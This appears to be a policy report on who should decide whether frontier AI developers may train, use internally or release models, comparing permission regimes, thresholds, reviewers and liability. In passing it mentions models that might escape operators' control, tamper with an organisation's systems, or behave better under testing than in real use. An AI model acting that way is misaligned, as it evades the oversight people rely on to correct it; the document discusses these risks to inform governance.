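# Who should decide whether a frontier AI developer may carry out its safety plan

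## The decision and the parties to it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Each new model they build is usually more capable than the last, and their published policies address the danger that a future model could help someone make a biological weapon, attack computer networks or escape its operators' control. Each company therefore needs a plan for continuing its work without causing a catastrophe. For now, the company itself mostly decides whether its plan is good enough, and legislators, officials and many of the companies' employees have begun to ask whether it should.

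The decision arises each time a company trains a new model. Its staff test the model, add safeguards and conclude that the company can use and sell it safely, and someone must then decide whether the company may go ahead. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, Madison Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe a dispute over this question in November 2026. She reported that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models, and there was talk of reserving future models for internal use. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if this hurt the company. Neither company needed an outside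 body's agreement to use such a model internally or train the next one.

### What the developer puts forward

A safety plan is a developer's strategy for developing, using and releasing more capable AI while avoiding severe harm. It covers what the company intends to build and how fast, which safety problems it expects to solve, what it will do if it fails to solve them, and what it needs from competitors and governments. Companies seldom publish their full plan in one place, so outsiders have to piece it together. The best single statement of Anthropic's plan is probably *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive. The plan is to stay in or near the lead, build carefully, publish safety methods so that rivals adopt them, press for legislation, and slow down through the most dangerous period. Amodei adds that the company would stop if it no longer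 believed that AI could be built safely.

Some parts of the plan are much more specific. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* include a goal from February 2026 to develop an in-house method for finding ways around the model's chemical and biological weapons safeguards. The method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders the company pays to find them. The company said it had "moderate confidence" that it would meet the goal by 1 January 2027, and it finished on 6 October.

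A safety framework is a narrower document, published by a developer to say which capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's, as excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), has two levels. In biology, a model reaches "High" when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches "Critical" when, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, safeguards must be in place during development, even if the company doesn't intend to release the model. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, traces parts of the California, New York and European Union rules to these voluntary documents.

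A safety case concerns one system in one setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It has four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The paper sketches a case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million a year. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to do such harm even if it tried. The evidence includes test results, expert consultation and a report from outside testers. The case lapses once the model has improved beyond a stated margin. The sketch is an illustration, and the paper does not claim that a case like it would be sound. Besides showing that a company followed its own framework, a safety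 case must justify that framework by explaining why a model below the company's thresholds is safe enough to deploy.

A risk report is a developer's periodic account of the risks its models pose and the safeguards in place. Anthropic issued one, its *Risk Report* (2026), in August. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company raised its risk rating for models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low" after a run of cybersecurity incidents. It also disclosed "Model 2", an unreleased model that its staff were already using heavily.

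In practice, these types of document overlap. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's safety framework, but it also contains much of the plan, with separate parts for recommendations to the whole industry, the roadmap, risk reports and governance. The August risk report bases its section on misalignment (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) on eight numbered claims, which is close to the form of a safety case. For a decision maker, a document's label matters less than how much approving it would commit them to. Accepting a safety case means accepting one system in one setting, not the next system or the strategy that leads to it.

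### Where a yes or no can fall

A plan goes forward in steps, and someone can allow or stop it at six points.

1. Starting a training run. Evidence is thinnest here, because the model does not exist yet. Eight of the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* nonetheless contain conditions for halting development, and Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model in order to improve security.
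2. Internal deployment, meaning the developer's use of the model inside the company, often before or without any release. Anthropic's researchers used Model 2 to write software and automate engineering work while the public had no access to it. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," the company's spokesperson told Mills.
3. Limited release, to selected customers or through narrow products. One idea under discussion in November was to keep the strongest models in-house and sell only products built on them, for business, science or mathematics.
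4. General release, to anyone who signs up. The developer still runs the model on its own computers, so it can watch for misuse, tighten safeguards or withdraw the service.
5. Release of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has a copy can run it, retrain it and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back.
6. Continuing the plan as a whole: whether the company should go on to build still more capable systems at all, and at what speed.

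The decision about the whole plan has no set time, and approving each step separately is not the same as approving the plan. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation of models carries an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that a decision maker finds 1 per cent just tolerable. The chance of at least one catastrophe over *n* generations is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 5 per cent over five generations and 18 per cent over twenty. A decision maker who approves twenty generations one at a time has accepted a total risk that they might well have refused if a developer had presented it all at once.

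Competition makes the whole-plan decision harder still. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower gains in capability, but a company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a rival. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, made the same point about companies and countries, and added that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. Refusing one developer permission can stop its next step but may do much less to reduce the overall danger.

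### Who decides and who advises

Here, a decision maker is anyone who can let a step go ahead or stop it. Permission is a decision by someone other than the company that the company needs, legally or in practice, before it can take the step. A chief executive's signature is therefore a decision but not permission. The table shows what each party can do in principle, though their ability to do it today varies a great deal.

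| Party | As decision maker | As adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Company leadership and board | Start, stop or release at any point where no outsider has a veto | Supply most of the evidence that others rely on |
| Independent assessors | No power of their own | Test models, audit safeguards and report what they find |
| Executive branch | Hold up a release, through legal powers or pressure | Test models and comment on the results |
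| Regulator | Refuse a step or attach conditions, where a statute allows it | Issue guidance and recommended standards |
| Legislature | Set general rules, or forbid a whole class of steps | Hold hearings and publish findings |
| Court | Uphold, order or lift a halt once someone brings a case | Very little |
| Public | Vote for legislators or, in some places, on a measure directly | Answer surveys and consultations, or sit on deliberative panels |

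A deliberative panel is a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence and then give a judgement.

In the usual sequence Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes a safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and the decision maker receives the case and the review. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision, but in other arrangements the two roles are strictly separate. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would eventually let private verifiers check whether developers follow their frameworks, but only the government could impose a binding consequence.

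Real arrangements can fall between the two columns. In an April 2026 policy change, Anthropic (2026) authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company, to request outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers. This gives the trust some control over the advice, but not a veto over the model. Government review that is meant to be advisory can also become binding in practice. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described the American scheme for examining models before release at a time when it was still unclear whether the scheme was truly voluntary. If a company expects to suffer for ignoring an adviser, the adviser is in effect a decision maker, but without the rules and rights of appeal that a statute would normally attach to the role.

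### How large the risk is, and whether anyone may impose it

Deciding whether a system is "safe enough" involves two questions. The first is how likely the system is to cause serious harm and how bad that harm would be. This is a factual question, and its answer may be very uncertain, but it does not depend on what anyone wants. The second is whether the company should be allowed to expose other people to a risk of that size, which is a value judgement that testing cannot settle.

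The safety-case sketch from Buhl and colleagues combines a factual claim with a judgment about acceptable risk. Evidence could disprove the claim that a model's chance of causing 1,000 deaths is below 10⁻⁷ a year, but it could not show that the limit should be 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹, or that 1,000 deaths is the right event to count. Two people who agree that the true figure is 10⁻⁶ might still disagree about whether to let the developer proceed, and more research on the model would not settle their disagreement. One might refuse because the figure is ten times the limit, while the other might accept because she expects the model to speed up cures for diseases that kill far more people.

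A developer knows more than anyone about its own model, so its view of the facts deserves weight, although it stands to profit if the plan is approved. It has no special standing to judge whether the risk is acceptable, because most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe are not its staff, shareholders or customers and have not agreed to the risk.

Company documents sometimes mix the questions together. When Anthropic raised a rating from "very low" to "low", readers could not tell from the words alone how far the probability had risen, or whether it was near a level at which the company would stop. Amodei argues that Anthropic, by pulling the industry towards better practice, can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. This is a factual claim, but nobody can observe the world without Anthropic to check it. Even if it is true, a person could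 still hold that the company may not impose the remaining risk on others without their agreement, just as a careful driver on a road full of reckless ones still needs a licence. The company could also reduce the overall risk and still exceed a fixed limit of the kind in the safety-case sketch, because that limit does not depend on how safe its competitors are.

Fact-finding can't be fully separated from value judgments, because choosing how much evidence to demand and who bears the burden of proof partly means choosing which mistakes are worse. Buhl and colleagues assume a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe; under the opposite assumption, the same inconclusive tests would lead to approval. ARI deals with this problem by assigning each task to an institution. The government may delegate the technical question of whether a developer follows its published framework,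 but it must always judge for itself whether the framework is adequate, because that bears on public policy. Adequacy also involves many technical questions, so ARI's rule mainly establishes who must answer for the result rather than separating facts from values, which may be more useful for designing a decision process.

### The position in December 2026

Developers still make most release decisions themselves, governments intervene in some, and no public body in the United States, Britain or the European Union grants permission for a developer's plan as a whole. ARI wrote in the summer that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on criteria it had not specified. Yet Executive Order 14409, signed in June, set up a voluntary scheme and ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment (Jordan Mills, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution"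 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the one-page accord that six companies signed at the White House in September as industry self-regulation. The laws of California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). A federal bill, the Great American AI Act, was still a discussion draft in December (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). On 7 December, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had rejected a national AI law, saying it could cut the country off from the newest models. The same day, California legislators introduced bills that would reach further into a developer's plan than any of these measures. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes one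 that would place outside evaluators inside the companies, another that would cap the share of computing power going to AI research and could limit how fast capabilities advance, and a third that would impose a moratorium.

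## Which steps need permission, and what kind of permission

One of the California bills of 7 December targets the company, and another targets an activity, the use of computing power for AI research. Anyone who designs a permission regime has to choose a target and decide which developers or models the rule covers, how much power the reviewer has, and what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer in time.

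### What needs permission

The usual proposal is to require permission for a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOPs, the individual arithmetic steps in a computation) to train. This approach helps reviewers by giving them something definite to test, as with a safety case. But developers constantly retrain, combine and extend their models, so someone has to decide when a changed model needs new permission. Requiring it for every adjustment would be unworkable, but a looser rule may miss a change that matters.

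*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that the law should cover the company instead. It gives examples of dangers that no test of a single model would find. A company might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to screen an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it.

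Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than like drugs. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory because of something its maker does, so drug law can regulate the product. But a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Under their approach, a company would report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in anything it trains, stores or runs. It would also report major decisions between those reports, whether it called them new models, updates or new training methods, so its duty to report wouldn't depend on where one model ends and the next begins. They leave open how strict the rules should be, from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. Regulating the company therefore settles whom a regulator supervises, but not what the company needs permission to do.

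A government can also require permission for particular activities. An article in Lawfare, an online legal journal, lists three stages that a government could license: acquiring the hardware, training and deployment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how weaker duties could develop into a requirement for approval of training runs. At first, companies would only have to notify the government of a planned frontier run. As the risks rose, they would have to submit a risk assessment, with evidence about expected capabilities, security and testing. Eventually they might need a regulator's approval for the run, as is already the case for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Belfield expects this to add little work for companies, because they already plan such expensive runs carefully. Belfield also suggests that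 governments make access to advanced chips conditional on compliance.

Acting this early helps because a thief can steal a model as soon as it exists, but nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for AI licensing, tries to manage this with two gates. Before training, the company gives the regulator a timetable, estimates of how capabilities will progress and proof of its security measures. During training, the regulator monitors the run and agrees with the company on the requirements the finished model must meet and the experiments that will test it. The regulator then decides whether the company may deploy the model.

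A whole plan is harder to license than a model or a training run, because it has no fixed starting point and companies keep revising it. The closest practical substitute is probably a company licence that expires, so that the developer has to justify its direction at each renewal. Another option is to regulate the activities that drive the plan forward. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving the process that produces better AI systems) would work without a much clearer definition. It is unclear, for example, whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, finds it more practical to require an evaluation before a developer uses an internal model to build its successor, though he asks who would set the criteria.

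### What a rule on release misses

A rule on release does not cover a company's internal use of a model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the testing organisation Apollo Research, predicts that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why the risk can be greater there than outside. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request, and may let the model read private code, run programs on company servers or launch training runs. Customers and independent researchers, who soon notice problems in a public product, never see the internal one.

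Kwon and Casper found gaps in each of the four sets of rules they examined. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make developers hand over code, data and model weights on request. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not apply to a system that stayed in-house. Officials also could not request material from a company they did not know about. California and New York laws do address internal use. They require confidential quarterly summaries of its risks and a review of the company's risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". The European Union's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which may include internal deployment, although Kwon and Casper describe the key boundaries as untested.

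Even with better definitions, it could be hard to tell when a developer needs permission. A company may assess a model in January, retrain it daily through February and connect it to new tools, so that by March its abilities are quite different. Staff can also go from trying out a model to depending on it without any single moment that counts as deployment. A regulator would have to create that moment, for example by requiring a decision before a developer lets a model launch training runs or change other models' code.

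Strict release rules could even make matters worse. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned, in comments on the website of the advocacy group Encode, that with extra barriers, companies would have advanced models for longer before independent experts could examine them.

### Which developers and models the rule covers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. Ideally the quantity would be danger, but nobody can measure that directly, so designers use something they can measure.

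Most existing thresholds use training compute, the number of operations (FLOP) it takes to train a model. A developer can estimate this before a run starts, and Belfield notes that only a few companies can afford a frontier run, once or twice a year. There is much less agreement about where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, four of which would ban training above a fixed limit. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷, so the strictest limit is a thousand times lower than the loosest. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds researchers divided over whether governments should use compute thresholds.

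Training compute has also become a poorer guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, almost certainly fell outside SB 1047's definition, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, yet it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Models of this type do better when they use more computation to produce each answer, a process called inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. A developer can also stay below a limit by fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of an existing one. It is also debatable whether a company should count a failed run or the computation that produced artificial training data. *Beyond Training* concludes that compute is still useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but is not enough to govern them afterwards.

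Measured capability is a more direct sign of danger, and developers' own safety frameworks already rely on it. But a company learns what a model can do only during or after training, which is too late for a decision about whether to train it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on spending, and their sample text covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Spending changes more slowly than the technology, officials without technical training can follow it, and a high threshold spares start-ups. American law already has ways of treating linked firms as one if a company divides its spending among subsidiaries to avoid the trigger, and with so few frontier developers this would be easy to spot.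 A more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers who spend far less, and they concede that they have no very good answer to it. A law could combine triggers, for example by covering any company that either exceeds the spending limit or has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. For a decision about releasing a finished model, measured capability seems the better test, because the model then exists and the reviewer can measure it.

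### How much power the reviewer has

The weakest form is notice, in which the developer tells the government what it is about to do and then does it. The California and New York laws are close to this because, as Just Security points out, they give regulators no power to halt deployment. Notice imposes little burden and teaches officials about the industry, but an official who receives an alarming report can do little except try to persuade the company. A waiting period, such as the 30-day window in the American scheme, adds time for testing and warnings but gives the government no formal right to refuse.

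With a veto, the company may not take the step until the reviewer agrees. A licence with conditions is a more flexible version. In *Certified Safe*, a successful applicant receives a deployment card that states where it may use the model and which safeguards it must keep in place.

With a power of recall, the regulator lets the step go ahead but can reverse it later. In 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft until inspectors had examined them. *Certified Safe* argues that a regulator with this power also controls decisions before launch, and is therefore effectively an approval regulator. ARI would give the American government a narrower emergency power, for imminent threats that existing standards do not cover, with prompt court review. But recall is of little use if the harm is quick or permanent. In 1937 the US Food and Drug Administration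 (FDA) sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve a toxic medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, but more than 100 people had died by the time they recovered the last of it. A model's published weights would be even harder to recall, because nobody can retrieve every copy.

A requirement to give notice can grow into a requirement to get approval. Belfield treats this as sensible development, but the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, sees a danger in it. China's algorithm registry began as a light requirement that applied after deployment. It became a licensing regime when officials started to withhold approval until models satisfied them on ideology as well as safety. A legislature that wants to require only notice could state in the law what officials may do with the information.

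### Silence and the burden of proof

The law has to specify what happens if a reviewer doesn't answer in time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposal for mandatory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. American drug law once set a similarly short deadline. Under the 1938 Act, the FDA had 60 days to reject a new drug, and Congress raised the limit to 180 days in 1962.

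If silence means refusal, an understaffed or hostile agency can stop a company by doing nothing. One compromise is to approve routine cases automatically. The advocacy group ControlAI proposes this for new uses of a licensed model that are substantially similar to existing ones and involve no significant gain in capability. The default could also depend on whether the company can undo the step. Silence might reasonably count as permission to launch an online service but not to publish a model's weights.

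The evidence will often be inconclusive, and the decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. Safety cases put that burden on the developer, who can pay for the tests. But proving that a general-purpose system is safe may be close to impossible, so a very demanding standard would amount to a ban. If the regulator must prove danger instead, the developer can proceed when evidence is missing, so it has less reason to look for any.

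The US Constitution may limit which kinds of permission a law can require. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think courts could treat licensing as a prior restraint, which is a requirement to get official permission before speaking. They expect courts to allow it if the scheme has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. These safeguards would be unnecessary if a court found that the rules were neutral about content. The Supreme Court has not yet ruled on whether a language model's output is protected speech. A law could probably still require the developer to produce the evidence, as long as it also requires the regulator to justify any refusal with reasons that will stand up in court.

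### The drug regulator as a model

Approval regulation combines required testing with a veto, and the best-known example is the FDA's control of new medicines. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked whether it would suit frontier AI. They explain that testing and the veto reinforce each other. The regulator usually sets a higher standard than the company would, so the company tests more than it otherwise might. Drug companies also depend on a stream of future products, which gives them a strong reason to keep the regulator's trust.

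This works partly because drug reviewers can measure risk. They know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and trials involve enough patients to estimate how often these occur. Some harms that people fear from AI have never happened, so reviewers have no frequency to estimate, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell recall that the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model may also behave better during a test than in real use. A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but developers and customers can alter a model, so the test results may no longer apply.

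Drug regulators can also observe what companies do. A company must register a new drug before testing it on people, and hospitals, statisticians and funding bodies know about the trials. An AI developer can test in private and choose what to share. Supervising companies closely takes many people. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even the FDA does not get all the follow-up studies it asks for. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do such studies.

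Finally, bans on unapproved drugs are fairly easy to enforce, because insurers and licensed medical providers stand between the maker and the patient. AI has no comparable network. Someone could also steal and use an unapproved model, whereas a failed drug usually goes unused. Large training runs need huge data centres, so the firms that supply computing power might detect them. That would make a ban on training easier to enforce than a ban on internal use, though developers could still move to countries with weaker rules.

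Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles to approval regulation are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, but they do not rule it out. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products, and added review before sale only in the 1930s. Regulators could similarly learn what to measure from lighter AI rules, although the two acknowledge that a catastrophe might happen first. *Certified Safe* is more optimistic because there are few frontier models and they are developed in stages much like those of a new aircraft. That argument seems right for public releases but less so for the constantly changing internal systems that Kwon and Casper describe.

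### The case against pre-approval

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro rejects the drug comparison altogether. He regards models as information products, closer to software or publishing than to medicine. Companies develop them in months, while the FAA's safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. He argues that foreign developers would continue to release capable models, some with open weights, so an American rule would burden American firms without keeping the technology from attackers.

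Castro thinks the deeper problem is insecure software, which attackers already exploit without advanced AI. The remedy is therefore better security, which delay could hinder. Defenders want the newest models too, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think protecting critical infrastructure would probably require deploying them broadly. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, likewise predicts that the proposal would improve security little and harm competition significantly.

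Castro also fears that politicians would use a veto to punish companies, a worry the Cato Institute (2026) shares. He would rather Congress give CAISI more money and keep testing cooperative.

The strongest reply is that the government already has a veto. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, calls a standing government veto over models "already the status quo" and argues for replacing it with mandatory, independent vetting. Ball, the co-author of the Carnegie paper, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the American scheme was officially voluntary but had become compulsory in practice, with developers needing approval. In October 2026, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI …* that the administration had still not published its framework. If these accounts are right, the realistic alternative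 to a statutory veto is an unwritten one, and Castro's warning about politics is a reason to put the rules into law.

The reply is weaker on foreign competition. An American veto cannot control what companies elsewhere release, and if they match a model within months, the veto provides only that much delay. The delay could still be valuable if it gives software companies time to repair flaws before attackers find them. It would help less against a model that could design a dangerous virus, but better software security would not protect against that either. Foreign competition is also a weaker argument against rules on internal use, where one danger is that a company loses control of its own system.

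### One developer under six designs

Suppose a developer spends $3 billion a year on AI research and takes these steps in a single year:

1. It trains a large model, A, with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. Its researchers use A to help build a successor.
3. It releases A as an online service.
4. It trains a small model, B, with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By computing for longer on each answer, B matches A at finding software flaws.
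5. It publishes B's weights.
6. Its board decides to hand most of the company's research over to AI systems.

The table shows which steps six possible designs would cover.

| Object | Trigger | Form | Default | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model at release | More than 10²⁶ FLOP in training | Veto | Silence permits | 3, if the reviewer answers in time; B is too small to count |
| Training run | More than 10²⁶ FLOP planned | Licence to train | Silence forbids | 1 |
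| Model, in use or on release | Measured ability to find software flaws | Licence with conditions | Silence forbids | 2, 3 and 5, if tests reveal the ability; 1 and 4 are over before anyone can measure it |
| Released model | Serious incident | Recall | Release stands until the regulator acts | 3, after the harm has begun; a recall cannot undo 5 |
| Company | More than $1 billion a year in research spending | Notice of major decisions | No answer needed | The regulator learns of all six but can stop none |
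| Company and its plan | More than $1 billion a year in research spending | Yearly licence and a veto over major steps | Silence permits 3 and forbids the rest | All six, if the company reports honestly and the regulator has enough staff |

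## How to compare the possible decision makers

Someone has to run each of these designs, and the same veto would work very differently if a chief executive, a safety agency or a panel of citizens held it. Six tests cover most disagreements about whom to trust: knowledge, incentives, independence, speed, accountability, and the right to impose risk on others.

### Six tests

Knowledge means being able to find mistakes in the developer's argument, not just follow it. An observer can ask what access the decision maker's staff have to the model, whether they can run their own experiments, and how many serious flaws they have found that the developer missed. If the staff write down predictions about new models, anyone can later check how many came true.

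Incentives are what the people deciding stand to gain or lose by approving or rejecting the plan. Their pay, shareholdings, career prospects and election dates are mostly easy to find out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Governments, like companies, worry about falling behind their rivals. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "We can't pause", because China would not.

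A decision maker can have no stake in the outcome and still lack independence. A regulator with a fixed salary and no shares in a developer may still rely on it for data, or serve a president who can dismiss her for rejecting its plan. A comparison should check who appoints, pays and can remove the decision maker, where its staff work after they leave, and whether it has ever refused a powerful applicant and kept its powers. A decision maker that needs the applicant's agreement before it can refuse is clearly not independent.

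Speed means both how long the decision maker takes to answer and how long it takes to reverse that answer when new evidence arrives. Delay is expensive for developers. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that they recoup a significant share of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. A comparison should use records of each decision maker's typical and slowest decision times, set against how quickly the model changes. A board that meets once a month can't supervise every change to an internal model that its developer retrains daily.

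Accountability means that someone can make the decision maker explain a decision, correct it and bear some consequence for a bad one. Published reasons, a right of appeal and a record of reversals are evidence of it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who assigned primary responsibility for most risks both to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Sharing responsibility this widely may be fair, but it makes it easier for each party to blame the others, so it helps to identify the person who would have to resign over a bad decision.

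Whether a decision maker has the right to impose risk is harder to observe, because it is partly a moral question. But some relevant facts are public: who gave the decision maker its mandate, whether the people at risk had a say in it, and whether they can withdraw it.

The tests conflict with one another. Many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for a developer, which may make them less independent, and appeals delay the final decision.

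### Private gain and shared loss

A simple model shows how much incentives could matter. Suppose a step has probability *p* of causing a catastrophe. The developer expects to gain *b* from the step and would lose *l* in the catastrophe. If it considers only itself, it goes ahead when *b* > *pl*, which means *p* < *b*/*l*. Society would gain *B* and could lose *L*, so the step should go ahead only when *p* < *B*/*L*.

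| | Gain | Loss in a catastrophe | Highest acceptable *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $20 billion | $500 billion | 4% |
| Society | $200 billion | $100 trillion | 0.2% |

These values are invented, but they illustrate the size of the problem. At a risk of 1 per cent, the developer has an expected gain of $15 billion, while society has an expected loss of $800 billion.

The gap arises because the developer receives 10 per cent of the gain but bears only 0.5 per cent of the loss. If it received only $1 billion of the gain, the two limits would be the same, and if it received less, it would be too cautious. The result depends heavily on *B*. Someone who expects an AI model to bring $4 trillion in benefits would put society's limit at 4 per cent too, while someone who counts human extinction as a loss far greater than $100 trillion would put it close to zero. The calculation also assumes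 that everyone agrees about *p*, that deaths can sensibly be priced in dollars, and that the developer is selfish. A chief executive who cares about strangers would behave as if *l* were larger.

Competition makes matters worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to deploy a powerful system. If the leader's system turns out to be unsafe, both suffer the same loss, so the size of that loss does not affect a developer's choice between going first and coming second. The leader deploys once the prize exceeds *I*/[π(1 − 2*S*)], where *I* is its investment, π is the chance that the system is safe, and *S* is the follower's share of the prize. With *I* at $10 billion, π at 90 per cent and *S* at 20 per cent, the leader deploys for any prize above about $18.5 billion.

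The paper's remedy is a liability that does not cancel out, because it falls only on the leader, which must set the money aside before deploying. If the leader must forfeit *F* when the system proves unsafe, the prize must exceed [*I* + (1 − π)*F*]/[π(1 − 2*S*)]. A deposit of $100 billion would double the necessary prize to $37 billion.

### How far liability can close the gap

Ordinary liability also works by raising *l*. In the first model, liability would have to raise the developer's loss from $500 billion to $10 trillion to lower its limit to 0.2 per cent. Making the developer pay the full $100 trillion would lower the limit too far, to 0.02 per cent, because the developer receives only a tenth of the benefit. It would then refuse many risks that society should accept.

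No company could pay $10 trillion. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" when it can't pay for the harm it causes. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no further financial reason to care how much worse it might be. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, put the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon could survive a liability of that size, but that it could bankrupt smaller developers. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophe through a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly, which would then have its own reasons to inspect them. Even so, $20 billion would cover only one five-hundredth of a $10 trillion loss.

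Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to get round this by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. According to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil, he would combine these damages with strict liability, under which victims need not prove carelessness, and with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes the aim as making developers expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. For the largest risks, the damages would have to be enormous. If a near miss is 100 times as likely as a $100 trillion catastrophe, each near miss must cost the developer $1 trillion. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely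 to give any warning.

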